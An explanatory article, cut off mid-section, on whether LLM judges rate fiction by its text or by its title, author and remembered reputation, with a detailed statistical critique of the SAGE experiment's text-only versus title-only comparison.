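# Do LLM judges rate fiction by its text or by its title and author, and how can one test it?

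## How a language model rates a story and what it may know besides the text

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People mostly use these models to write, but they also use them to grade writing. A model used for grading is called an LLM judge. When prompted, it scores one text or picks the better of two.

The alternatives to LLM judges are poor for fiction. Human readers are slow and cost money. Older automatic measures count how many words a text shares with a reference text, which makes little sense for stories because there is no single correct way to tell one, as Liu, Joshi and Dawson point out in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). But an LLM judge's prompt may include a title and an author's name, and its training text may have included the story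 along with decades of essays about it. A high score could then reflect the author's fame rather than the story's quality.

### Prompt, rubric and score

The prompt carries the instructions, the story and whatever else the user puts in. A prompt for a single quality might read:

> You are a fiction editor. Judge only the characters in the story below, not its plot or style. 9–10: every main character has motives a reader can follow and believe. 5–6: some do, others merely serve the plot. 1–2: none do. Give your reasons first, with examples from the story, then one whole number from 1 to 10.
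>
> Title: The Metamorphosis
>
> Author: Franz Kafka
>
> Story: [full text]

A rubric explains what each score means. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, wrote a fuller one, in which the top score means the work is ready for publication and the bottom score means the quality is absent or harms the story. They had the judge rate each of 14 criteria, such as pacing, in a separate run. Separate runs make sense because when Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, first asked a judge for 11 scores at once, the scores tended to move together. They didn't show the difference between a fluent but derivative story and a rough but original one.

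Even with a careful rubric, the same score can mean different things from different models. Liu, Bahja and Lee gave their rubric to three models. One gave a 10 in 93 percent of its scores, so a 9 from it was a relatively low score, and the researchers dropped it. The most common score was 8 for the second model and 7 for the third, and these two agreed only weakly about the stories (an intraclass correlation of 0.206, where 1 is perfect agreement).

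A judge can also be asked to choose between stories instead of giving each a number. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, distinguish scoring one text at a time, comparing two, and ranking a longer list. The first two matter most for fiction. A prompt for comparing two stories can be very short. The one in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gives both stories and ends with "The more creative response is Response", and the result depends on the probabilities the model assigns to A and B as the next word. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains a model for creative writing, prefers pairs on the grounds that relative preferences fit human intuition better and vary less with the difficulty of the writing task. However, comparing two stories does not measure how good either one is. The answer may also depend on which story comes first, so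 Chen and colleagues ran every pair in both orders.

### Where people use the ratings

Many of these ratings go into benchmarks that rank language models by how well they write. For *WebNovelBench*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2025) had an LLM judge score about 4,000 Chinese web novels on eight qualities, then placed the output of 24 language models on the resulting scale.

Judges also help train models to write stories. The judge scores a model's stories, and training makes high-scoring stories more likely, so the model also learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge during training. It used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for most of the final evaluation, to lower the risk of fitting the model to one judge's preferences.

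Another use is screening submissions. Publishers Weekly describes an AI tool from Trilogy Group that scores manuscripts out of 100 to help editors decide which ones deserve a closer look. A notice in the tool advises against relying on the score alone. It is unclear how far this practice has spread; Jane Friedman's *AI & the Slush Pile* reports lots of experimenting but no implementation yet. Screening depends most heavily on the individual rating, because the decision rests on the score of one story, often by an unknown writer.

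### How well judges match human readers

LLM judges do well on simple texts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate single sentences for sentiment and toxicity. The models' average scores differed from the human average by about 0.11 points on a seven-point scale.

Tutone and his co-authors gave 200 short stories, half written by people and half by language models, to 115 human readers and to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Neither the readers nor the model had any information about where a story came from. For the human-written half, the researchers compared the model's ratings with the readers' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put all the stories in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The highest value was 0.31, for richness of detail, while creativity came to 0.23 and surprise to 0.01. Leaving ties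 aside, a tau of *t* means that two raters agree on the order of a share (1 + *t*)/2 of all pairs, so these values correspond to roughly 66, 62 and 50 percent agreement, where 50 percent is chance. The model gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while the human readers rated the two halves about equally. Only about two people rated each story, however, so the readers' averages are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them.

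LLM judges also often disagree with human preferences in pairwise tests, which have more data. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum and counts the story with clearly more upvotes as the preferred one. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73 percent of pairs. Models trained on other pairs from the forum reached 78 percent, and small open models without such training reached 56 to 60 percent. On a different set of creative-writing pairs, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 picked the preferred text 53 percent of the time without a rubric and 57 percent with one. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, scored 64 percent either way. Newer judges may well do better, but greater general ability evidently does not guarantee closer agreement with human preferences.

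In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of picking the preferred story out of four. The best existing model was right 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For most items, though, four other language models had voted on the right answer before people checked it, so part of that score may reflect agreement among models.

A 2024 study by Chhun and colleagues, described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, is more favourable to the use of LLM judges in benchmarks. The judges rated 1,056 stories, and their ratings agreed closely with human opinion on which story-writing system was better, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. Averaging probably explains much of this difference, because errors that vary from story to story cancel out over hundreds of stories but not for one manuscript.

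Errors that favour a whole class of stories do not cancel out. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge built to match human ratings, which reached a correlation of 0.644 with them on an earlier collection of stories. The judge then compared 60 new pairs, each with one story from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning and one from a model without that training. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3 percent of pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55.2 percent of their votes.

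The readers in that experiment barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.070 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff got 0.86 on the same measure for the sentiment of single sentences. An LLM judge therefore had little consensus to match, and a near-unanimous verdict from it hides the readers' disagreement. Most users would probably miss this, because few studies compare the judge with human readers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis in which fewer than 8 percent of text-generation studies with an LLM judge had checked it against human judgement.

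### Three routes to a score

The judges in *LitBench* and in the study by Tutone and colleagues saw stories without names attached, so their errors arose from the text alone. An author's name or a model's memory of a story could also influence its rating. The opening of Kafka's "The Metamorphosis", in which Gregor Samsa wakes to find himself changed into a gigantic insect, illustrates both possibilities. Wang and Zhou (2026) use it as their example in *SAGE*, a framework for literary evaluation with language models.

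Suppose first that the judge gets the story with no heading. It may give a high score because of what is on the page, such as the matter-of-fact voice or the way Gregor, on his back with far too many legs, frets about the train he has missed. This is the text route, and presumably the one most users believe they are measuring. It doesn't guarantee good judgement. The preference for reasoning models, for instance, partly followed sentence length. But the same features would count in the same way in a story by an unknown author.

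A title, an author, a file name or a note on who wrote the story is surface metadata, which is information attached to a story but not part of it. Putting Kafka's name above one of his stories may raise the score a language model gives it, and could do the same for a story he never wrote.

Even without the title and author, a model may recognise the story and return a score that reflects its reputation. The first sentence still contains the words "Gregor Samsa", and the training text of any large model very probably included the story and a good deal of what critics have said about it. According to the survey by Liu, Joshi and Dawson, Chun (2024) deliberately used this kind of memory by asking a model about films without supplying the scripts, whereas Tian and colleagues (2024) tried to keep it out by using only film synopses from the 2020s and rewording the titles.

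The effects of metadata and recognition both depend on what the model has already learned. Kafka's name, for example, can affect a score only if the model has learned something about Kafka. The user supplies the metadata and can remove it, but the clues that identify a famous story are part of the story. With an unpublished story by an unknown writer, the model has nothing to recognise, and the byline conveys only what the name itself suggests.

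### Why fiction is a hard case

Knowing who the author is would hardly matter when grading arithmetic, because anyone can check a sum. Fiction has no correct score to check against, so researchers compare a judge's ratings with upvotes, prizes or critics' opinions, and some of these are themselves measures of fame. In *WebNovelBench*, Lin and colleagues validated their judge by having it score the opening chapters of 25 novels that had won the Mao Dun Literature Prize, a major Chinese award. The novels came out near the top, which would happen if the judge had a good sense of prose, but also if it recognised the novels.

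Reputation is also real evidence of quality, which makes the problem worse. Suppose critics admire 45 of 50 stories by writers of acknowledged classics and 15 of 50 by forgotten magazine writers. A judge that calls a story good whenever its author wrote a classic agrees with the critics on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 stories without using the text. If the same judge rates 100 manuscripts by unknown writers, of which 20 are good, it rejects them all. It is still right about 80 of the 100, but it misses all 20 good stories, which are the ones the editor wants to find.

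Whether a judge is wrong to use an author's name therefore depends on what the rating is for. Someone who wants the best guess at how critics regard a story should take the author's record into account, especially if their own reading is unreliable. An editor looking for new writers, or anyone comparing or training models on new stories, wants to know about the text itself. A judge that relies on names will serve them badly, even if it rates the classics well.

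Accuracy on well-known work cannot show whether a judge assessed the text or relied on what it already knew about the work. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the judge receives. In the text-only condition, the judge sees the story without its title or author. Wang and Zhou call this "content-limit" and applied it to 100 stories. In the title-only condition, their "title-limit", the judge sees the title and author without the story. In a label swap, the experimenter keeps the text fixed and changes only the information about its origin. None of these is foolproof with a story as famous as Kafka's. The text-only condition leaves Gregor Samsa's name in the first sentence, and the name could also expose the false label in a label swap.

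## One hundred stories rated from the text and then from title and author alone

Wang and Zhou had an LLM judge score each of 100 stories twice, once from the text alone and once from the title and author alone. The two average scores differed by at most 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They described the experiment in May 2026 and again in September, in a revised paper with added checks and a bolder conclusion.

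### The stories

Fifty of the stories are canonical, meaning that universities teach them and anthologies keep reprinting them. They date from 1835 to 1990, and their authors include Chekhov, Kafka, Joyce, Borges, Lu Xun and Woolf. The judge read all of them in English, many in translation.

Another 30 are pulp stories published between 1880 and 1950 in commercial magazines such as *Weird Tales* and *Black Mask*. Wang and Zhou wanted competent storytelling for a mass market, without the first group's critical standing. The two groups differ less clearly in fame than in prestige, though. The pulp authors include Burroughs and Lovecraft, and many critics have since taken an interest in Lovecraft.

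Language models wrote the last 20 stories, which come from the *Story Evaluation Dataset* by lars76, a public collection of 8,520 stories that 15 models produced from simple prompts giving a subject and a length. The models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes them small as well as old by the standards of late 2026. Wang and Zhou deliberately varied the quality, choosing ten stories with high scores in the dataset (3.58 to 3.78 out of 5), five with average scores and five with low ones. Half of the group is therefore not even these models' best work, and the group's average is a poor guide to how well current models write.

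Wang and Zhou say that the dataset's quality scores came from people, but according to lars76 they came from four language models. One of the four was Llama 3.3 70B, which gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity in the study by Tutone and colleagues. The labels "high", "average" and "low" for these 20 stories are therefore based on other LLM judges' ratings.

Length is a second problem. Wang and Zhou say that all 100 stories run from 2,000 to 8,000 words, a range they chose to control for length. But lars76 puts the complete stories in the dataset at about 1,000 to 2,000 words. If that is right, the machine-written stories are the shortest in the study, or close to it, and length could explain some of the difference between them and the human-written ones.

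### Twelve qualities and five rounds

SAGE has six layers. The first three use fixed rules to measure observable features of a text, and Wang and Zhou left them out of this experiment. The other three need interpretation, so an LLM judge scores them. Each of these three has four qualities, which Wang and Zhou call dimensions.

| Layer | Quality | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Intersectional power dynamics | How complex the power relations are, for example between classes or sexes |
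| Cultural | Cultural voice and perspective | Whether the narration treats a culture as familiar or as strange |
| Cultural | Cultural specificity | Precise detail of time, place, custom and objects |
| Cultural | Cultural pattern complexity | Whether several ways of ordering social life meet in the story |
| Emotional | Affective complexity | Mixed, contradictory or changing emotions |
| Emotional | Psychological interiority | Access to the characters' thoughts and motives |
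| Emotional | Emotional granularity | Fine distinctions, such as grief as opposed to melancholy |
| Emotional | Emotional-narrative coherence | Whether emotions arise from the events |
| Existential | Life philosophy | A coherent position on how to live |
| Existential | Moral reflection | Depth of ethical inquiry |
| Existential | Human condition | Treatment of death, suffering and other limits |
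| Existential | Meaning exploration | How the story builds or undermines a sense of meaning |

Wang and Zhou use well-known works to argue that a story can have one of these qualities without another. In their view, "The Metamorphosis" has high emotional coherence, because Gregor's feelings follow from his situation, but low interiority, because the narration reports those feelings flatly. The judge's scores separate the layers less sharply, with correlations between layers of 0.649 to 0.683, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Wang and Zhou take any value below 0.7 as a sign that the layers are distinct. These values are just below that threshold, and a story that scored well on one layer usually scored well on the others too.

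The judge was GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* documentation describes it as a faster, cheaper version of GPT-5, lists its knowledge cutoff as May 2024, and now marks it as deprecated. Like the story generators, the judge is an older and smaller model, and a current one might behave differently in either condition.

For each layer, the judge worked through five rounds in one conversation:

1. It scored the four qualities from 1 to 5, gave its confidence in each score and cited evidence.
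2. It looked for bias in its own answer. On the emotional layer, for instance, it asked itself whether it had mistaken restraint for shallowness. On the cultural layer it looked for invented facts.
3. It checked that it had kept to the layer in question.
4. It reviewed the evidence. At this point it could change its confidence but not its scores.
5. It confirmed or adjusted the scores.

The rubric describes scores of 4.5 to 5 as exceptional, 4 to 4.5 as strong, 3 to 3.5 as moderate, 2 to 2.5 as weak, and 1 to 1.5 as absent or negligible. It doesn't describe scores between 3.5 and 4, where four of the six layer averages for the human-written stories fall.

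Between the fourth and fifth rounds, 98.8 percent of scores moved by less than 0.3 points. Wang and Zhou call this convergence and count it as evidence of reliability. This seems like weak evidence, because the judge could see its earlier answers and had just spent three rounds checking them. A harder test would be to start a new conversation and see whether the judge gave the same scores.

### How independent the validator was

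After the five rounds, a validator scored the same story. Its score was within 0.5 points of the judge's more than 94 percent of the time, and the average difference was below 0.3. Wang and Zhou call the validator independent, and according to the main text of the May paper, it had no access to the judge's output. But according to the appendix, it received the complete five-round conversation, and the prompt printed there tells it to be skeptical, look for unsupported claims in the judge's reasoning, and compare its own scores with the judge's.

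In September, Wang and Zhou again say that the validator had no access to the judge's output. But they still list analysing agreement and detecting bias and hallucination among its tasks, and it is hard to see how it could do these without the judge's answers. Perhaps the validator gave its scores first and saw the conversation afterwards, but they don't say so in either description of its role.

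This matters for the 94 percent because a second reader who has seen the first reader's marks and reasons will tend to give similar marks. Even if the validator saw neither, in the main experiment it was another run of GPT-5-mini, so it would share any biases the judge had. No human critics rated the stories. Wang and Zhou acknowledge this in both papers and say that validation against professional critics is still essential.

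### Two conditions and two different tasks

In the text-only condition, the prompt tells the judge to rely "ONLY on what is present in the text itself", to ignore anything it knows about literary works and authors, and to cite passages for every claim.

In the title-only condition, the judge's instructions are to work out what critics and scholars think of the story, naming particular critics where relevant, noting disagreements, and considering whether opinion has changed over time. It should base its scores on "the weight of scholarly consensus" and leave out its personal judgement wherever the scholars give clear guidance.

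In Kafka's "A Hunger Artist," for example, the dying artist explains that he fasted only because he never found a food he liked. A judge with the text could quote this confession as evidence for a high score on meaning exploration. A judge with only the title and Kafka's name would have to recall what critics have said about the story. Removing the text therefore does more than limit what the judge knows. It also changes the task from evaluating the story to reporting other people's evaluations on the same scale.

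Rating a story from its title and author alone makes sense for Kafka, and perhaps for Lovecraft, but makes very little sense for the machine-written stories. The columns that lars76 lists for the dataset include the prompt, theme, time period and model name, but no title or author. It is unclear what the judge received instead. Wang and Zhou may have taken a title from the opening of the generated text or made one up, and they may have given the model's name as the author. The choice could affect the scores, because a judge that sees "Phi-4" as the author can infer that a machine wrote the story.

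The judge also could not have known of any criticism of these stories. Its training knowledge ends in May 2024, and the collection in its present form is later than that, because one of the dataset's four evaluators is a version of Mistral Small from January 2025. Yet Wang and Zhou report that all 600 evaluations (100 stories, three layers, two conditions) produced a complete set of scores. In sixty of them, the judge was asked for the scholarly consensus on stories that no scholar had discussed. It must have based those scores on something else, such as the sound of a title, a model's name or a default for unknown work.

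Wang and Zhou say they have released the scores for all 600 evaluations, the prompts, the analysis scripts and a catalogue of the stories with their metadata. The catalogue probably lists the titles of the machine-written stories.

### Average scores in the two conditions

The averages over all 100 stories were as follows.

| Layer | Text-only | Title-only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 3.63 | 3.65 | +0.02 |
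| Emotional | 3.98 | 3.93 | −0.05 |
| Existential | 3.60 | 3.59 | −0.01 |

The largest difference, 0.05, is one eightieth of the scale's range. Wang and Zhou also ran paired t-tests to check whether the average difference between each story's two scores was further from zero than chance would easily explain. They found no such difference on any layer (all p > 0.05) and call this result mode invariance.

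The September paper looks at each category of story separately, and the average scores in the two conditions differ by at most 0.09 points in any category. It is therefore unlikely that effects in different categories cancelled out in the overall average, with famous titles raising the scores of the canonical stories and unknown titles lowering those of the machine-written ones. Individual stories within a category could still have moved up or down by much more. The May paper gives no figure for how closely the two conditions matched story by story.

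### Canonical, pulp and machine-written stories

Scores differed far more between categories than between conditions. The next table gives each category's average score, followed in brackets by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average.

| Layer | Canonical | Pulp | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 3.96 (0.41) | 3.83 (0.36) | 2.55 (0.62) |
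| Emotional | 4.15 (0.31) | 4.04 (0.24) | 3.36 (0.59) |
| Existential | 3.95 (0.57) | 3.68 (0.56) | 2.59 (0.57) |
| All three | 4.02 | 3.85 | 2.83 |

Each of these averages pools the two conditions, so half of its scores came from a judge that had not seen the story.

The machine-written stories came last on every layer, 1.19 points below the canonical ones overall. The gap was 0.79 on the emotional layer and about 1.4 on each of the other two. Wang and Zhou present this difference between layers as the central finding of the September paper. They argue that language models can pick up emotional patterns from the fiction in their training data, whereas cultural criticism and philosophical depth require a writer to take a stance. They add that pulp writers also worked to formulas but still scored well above the models on all three layers.

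Twenty stories by small models, half of them chosen because their scores were average or low, are weak evidence for that claim. The result applies at most to those models, and perhaps not even to them if the judge marked the stories down in the title-only condition for having no critical reputation.

The gap between canonical and pulp fiction is only 0.17 points. This is surprising because half of the scores came from a prompt about scholarly opinion, and the critical consensus would be expected to put Joyce far above a writer for *Black Mask*. The gap in the title-only condition alone must also have been small, less than 0.3 points, because the two conditions differed so little within each category.

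The two papers differ on whether this gap is statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance in the choice of stories. In May, Wang and Zhou reported that canonical stories scored significantly higher than pulp on all three layers (p < 0.001), although elsewhere in the same paper they give p < 0.01 for the cultural layer. In September, they reported no significant difference on any layer (p > 0.05).

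The published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough check. The judge scored each story under two conditions, so the result depends on whether each story counts once or twice.

| Layer | Canonical minus pulp | p, each story counted once | p, each story counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Emotional | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Existential | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

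Neither way of counting gives p < 0.001 on any layer. Counting each story once is sounder, since two ratings of the same story are not independent. Only the existential layer then has p < 0.05, and it is no longer significant after a correction for comparing three pairs of categories. The September version is therefore much closer to what the numbers support. SAGE clearly separates these machine-written stories from the human-written ones, but there is little evidence that it separates canonical stories from pulp stories.

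### A second model and the critics' rankings

In the September paper, a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, also rated 30 of the stories as a check. Its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.775 across the three layers. The correlation was 0.812 on the cultural layer, 0.797 on the existential layer and 0.636 on the emotional layer. Wang and Zhou conclude that SAGE's reliability comes from its design and not from one particular model.

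The two models agreed less on the scores themselves. Claude gave lower scores than GPT-5-mini on every layer, by 0.44 to 0.59 points on average. The mean absolute difference between their scores was 0.647 points, above the maximum of 0.5 that Wang and Zhou accept between the judge and the validator. A cut-off chosen with one model would not carry over to the other.

Much of the correlation probably reflects the large gap between human-written and machine-written stories. The averages in this subset are about what ten stories from each category would give. In such a mix, two judges that agreed only on the average for each category would already correlate at roughly 0.64 on the cultural layer, 0.52 on the existential and 0.42 on the emotional. By the same rough calculation, the two models would correlate at around 0.4 to 0.6 within a category. That is still real agreement, but it is well below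 0.775, and an editor choosing between stories of the same kind would depend on the lower figure.

Wang and Zhou also compared SAGE's rankings with critical opinion, in place of ratings by human critics. SAGE ordered 13 of 15 pairs of stories with well-established reputations the same way as the critics. It agreed with them on all five emotional and all five existential pairs. Both disagreements were on the cultural layer, where Lu Xun, a founder of modern Chinese fiction, scored below Raymond Carver and Robert W. Chambers, a writer of Gothic tales from the 1890s. Wang and Zhou suggest that critics may have undervalued the cultural detail in Carver and Chambers. That could be so, but counting SAGE's disagreements with critics as insights would make the test hard to fail.

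The paper gives a p-value of 0.031 for the result of 13 out of 15, but that is the probability of getting five pairs out of five right by tossing a coin. The probability of getting 13 or more out of 15 is about 0.004, so chance is an even less likely explanation than the paper suggests. The bigger problem is that a judge that had only memorised the reputations would also pass.

### How Wang and Zhou interpret the match

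In the May paper, Wang and Zhou consider two explanations for the near-identical averages. The optimistic one is that the judge picks up real properties of the stories, either by analysing the text or by drawing on generations of criticism. If critics have mostly been right about these works, both methods should give similar scores.

Their more cautious explanation is that the text-only condition never fully excluded what the judge already knew. The style of a well-known work could trigger associations from training even if the judge doesn't explicitly identify the author. Many of the older stories are freely available on sites such as Project Gutenberg, so they were probably in the judge's training data. In *What is Good?* (2026), the model named the author or the work in its reasoning for 6 of 30 texts. The instruction to ignore prior knowledge may not help much, since a model can be influenced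 by a name it leaves out of its answer.

Wang and Zhou thought in May that the truth was probably some of both. But they concluded that SAGE can be applied "with equal confidence" to texts with and without an established critical reception, which would include new work by unknown writers.

By September, Wang and Zhou had dropped most of their caution. They now treat the match between the conditions as ruling out reputation retrieval, the possibility that the judge scores a story by recalling how critics regard it. The comparison still comes from the same 600 evaluations by GPT-5-mini. The September paper adds a breakdown by category, including the 20 stories that had no critical reputation to recall and whose titles and authors remain unclear.

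## What agreement between the two conditions can and cannot show

The name "mode invariance" makes the match between the two conditions sound like a good quality in a judge. Some kinds of invariance are good. For example, an editor wants a judge to give a story the same score whether the name above it is Kafka's or an unknown writer's. But Wang and Zhou did not test for this, because they never gave their judge a text and a name together.

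### Two kinds of invariance

Write *s*(text, label) for the score a judge gives when it sees a text with a label beside it, such as a title and author. Cue invariance means that the score of a fixed text stays the same when an irrelevant label changes:

*s*(text, label A) = *s*(text, label B)

Mode invariance compares scores that have no input in common:

average of *s*(text, no label) = average of *s*(no text, label)

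A judge can have cue invariance without mode invariance, or the reverse. A judge that scores only the writing and ignores names might give every story a 3 when it has no text. It would have perfect cue invariance, but its two averages would differ unless its scores for the texts happened to average 3. Another judge might score every story by its author's reputation, using the name if the prompt gives it and otherwise working out the author from the style. Its averages would match perfectly, but it would give a dull story with Kafka's name on it the same score as one of Kafka's own. An editor should prefer the judge that ignores names, even though the judge that relies on reputation would do better on a test of mode invariance.

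The test goes wrong because a judge without the text cannot assess the writing. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges look for claims that a source document didn't support, both with and without the document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.775 to 0.795 with the document and 0.565 to 0.587 without it, where 0.5 is chance, so even the weakest judge with the document beat the strongest one without it. A better model cannot recover a distinction that its input doesn't contain. It can only fall back on what it already knows, which Kumar and colleagues found to be a partial and unreliable substitute.

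A title-only score must come almost entirely from the judge's memory or a guess, so a text-only score that matches it agrees with what the judge remembered or guessed.

The SAGE prompts also change both the question and the information given to the judge, so the effects of the two changes could cancel out. Suppose that removing the text lowers scores by 0.3 points because the judge is cautious about stories it cannot see, and that asking for the critics' view raises scores by 0.3 points because critics mostly write about stories they admire. The average difference would be zero even though both changes affected the scores. Only an experiment that uses the same question in both conditions could rule this out.

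### Equal averages can hide complete disagreement

Here are invented scores for six stories.

| Story | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| Title-only | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.25 |

The story with the best text-only score has the worst title-only score. The correlation is −1, and the two scores for a story differ by 1.5 points on average, but the positive and negative differences cancel out. Wang and Zhou's paired t-test checks only whether the mean of these signed differences is zero, so here it would give p = 1, the strongest possible result in favour of mode invariance.

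Real judges are unlikely to disagree this neatly, but equal averages do hide large disagreements in practice. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied LLM judges that look for the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, read each record from the start and found the right step in 82 of 163 failures. A simple classifier that saw only the words of one step at a time also found 82, but only 36 were failures that both methods got right. That is slightly fewer than the 41 or so expected if their successes were unrelated (82 × 82 / 163).

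Detecting this requires measuring agreement story by story, for example with the correlation between each story's two scores and the average size of the difference between them. Wang and Zhou report neither. But a correlation across all 100 stories could mislead because the gaps between the categories inflate it, as they do the correlation between GPT-5-mini and Claude.

Wang and Zhou's published category averages and standard deviations for the cultural layer show how large this effect could be. If each condition had these averages and standard deviations, and a story's two scores were unrelated within its category, the two conditions would vary together only because the categories have different averages. The correlation would then equal the share of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) that lies between categories.

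- The overall average is 0.5 × 3.96 + 0.3 × 3.83 + 0.2 × 2.55 = 3.64.
- The variance between categories is 0.5 × 0.32² + 0.3 × 0.19² + 0.2 × 1.09² = 0.30, where 0.32, 0.19 and 1.09 are the distances of the category averages from 3.64.
- The variance within categories is 0.5 × 0.41² + 0.3 × 0.36² + 0.2 × 0.62² = 0.20.
- The correlation is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60.

If the judge's two scores for a story had nothing in common except the effect of the story's category, they would still correlate at 0.60 for the cultural layer, which would look like respectable agreement, at 0.41 for the emotional layer and at 0.45 for the existential layer. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the low scores of the machine-written stories. Without those stories, the figure for the cultural layer drops to about 0.03. Under the same assumptions, and with roughly normal scores, a story's two scores would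 differ by about half a point on average, ten times the largest difference between the overall averages.

The correlation within each category is more informative, though it too depends on which stories the researchers chose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that human and LLM ratings of individual samples of chatbot behaviour correlated at only 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Agreement rose substantially once the researchers averaged the ratings across each model's samples. They caution that they deliberately picked samples with low, middling and high scores, which widens the range and makes agreement look stronger. Wang and Zhou chose their machine-written stories in a similar way, so a correlation within that group would look stronger too.

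Two sets of scores can correlate very highly and still differ widely in individual cases. *FindLink* (2026) had people and an LLM judge score the output of 12 AI systems. The systems' average scores from the two correlated at 0.958, but one system received 3.48 out of 5 from the human reviewers and 2.25 from the judge. A report on agreement should therefore include the size of the gaps as well as the correlation.

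### A non-significant difference is not proof of a match

Wang and Zhou infer that the averages match because the t-tests found no significant difference, overall or within any category. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this kind of inference one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. A test can find no significant difference because there is none worth mentioning, or because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. A small enough evaluation will never detect anything, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out.

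An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two conditions differ by enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule this out. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure, explained for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), is to run two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a true difference above the upper limit of the margin, and the other whether they rule out a true difference below the lower limit. The conditions count as equivalent only if the data rule out both. With the usual 5 percent threshold for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

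In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), for example, listeners' average ratings of two audio models differed by 0.115 points on a five-point scale, with a 90 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The whole interval was within the margin of ±0.25, so the models passed the equivalence test.

The machine-written stories in SAGE would probably not pass the same test. The largest difference that Wang and Zhou found within a category was 0.09 points. They don't say which category it was, but suppose it was this one, with its 20 stories. They also don't publish the standard deviation of the differences between each story's two scores, so assume 0.6. Then:

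- The standard error is 0.6 / √20 = 0.134.
- The 90 percent interval is 0.09 ± 1.729 × 0.134, or about −0.14 to 0.32, where 1.729 is the value from the t-distribution for 20 pairs.

An ordinary t-test on these numbers gives p ≈ 0.5, so the difference is not significant. But the results don't establish equivalence either, because the interval extends past 0.25. With only 20 stories, we can't tell whether the true gap is zero or 0.3 points. About 40 stories with the same difference and spread would be just enough to establish equivalence.

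The assumed standard deviation of 0.6 for the differences isn't especially pessimistic. Given the published spread of cultural scores in this group, it implies that a story's two scores correlate at about 0.5. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be about 0.88 and the interval would run from −0.25 to 0.43.

The match across all 100 stories is much more secure. Even if a story's two scores were unrelated within every category, the 90 percent intervals for all three layers would stay within ±0.15. Wang and Zhou could therefore probably have shown that the overall averages are equivalent within a margin of ±0.25. But their case against reputation retrieval depends on their weaker claim that the match holds within each category.

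The right margin depends on how people will use the scores. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, how small a result could be and still change what someone does. For SAGE, ±0.25 seems too wide because it exceeds the gap between canonical and pulp stories. A margin of ±0.1 would be more useful, but with a standard deviation of 0.6 it requires about 100 stories in a category, even if the observed difference is zero.

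This is a common problem with equivalence tests. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an LLM can replace human annotators, needs substantially more items to show that the LLM is equivalent to them than to show that it is no worse. Researchers may be tempted to choose a margin that fits after seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the narrowest margin that each of its results would have passed, but treats these margins only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

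Even a properly demonstrated equivalence may reflect a weakness in the measurement. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked ten professional translators to score Korean translations. Some documents came from a single translation system. Others were patchworks in which each passage came from a different system, so style and word choice could change between passages. On a 100-point scale, the single-system documents averaged 86.11 and the patchworks 86.93, which was equivalent within the ±3 margin the researchers had set in advance. Yet when other readers compared the two kinds side by side, they picked out the single-system document 87.3 percent of the time, so people could see a difference that the scores didn't reflect.

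Averages are not enough, because in the same experiment context changed how the translators scored particular documents while leaving the averages almost unchanged. The translators also scored each passage in isolation, and these scores explained 52 percent of the variation in scores for the patchworks but only 20 percent for the coherent documents.

SAGE does distinguish between some groups of stories, since it scores the machine-written ones more than a point below the others. But its scores for the human-written stories vary little. On the emotional layer, most are within half a point of 4. If the judge gives about 4 to almost any published story by a human author, its averages will match whether it reads the text or sees only the title.

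### Why the scores might match

Suppose that the averages really are the same. At least five explanations would fit, and they make different predictions about individual stories.

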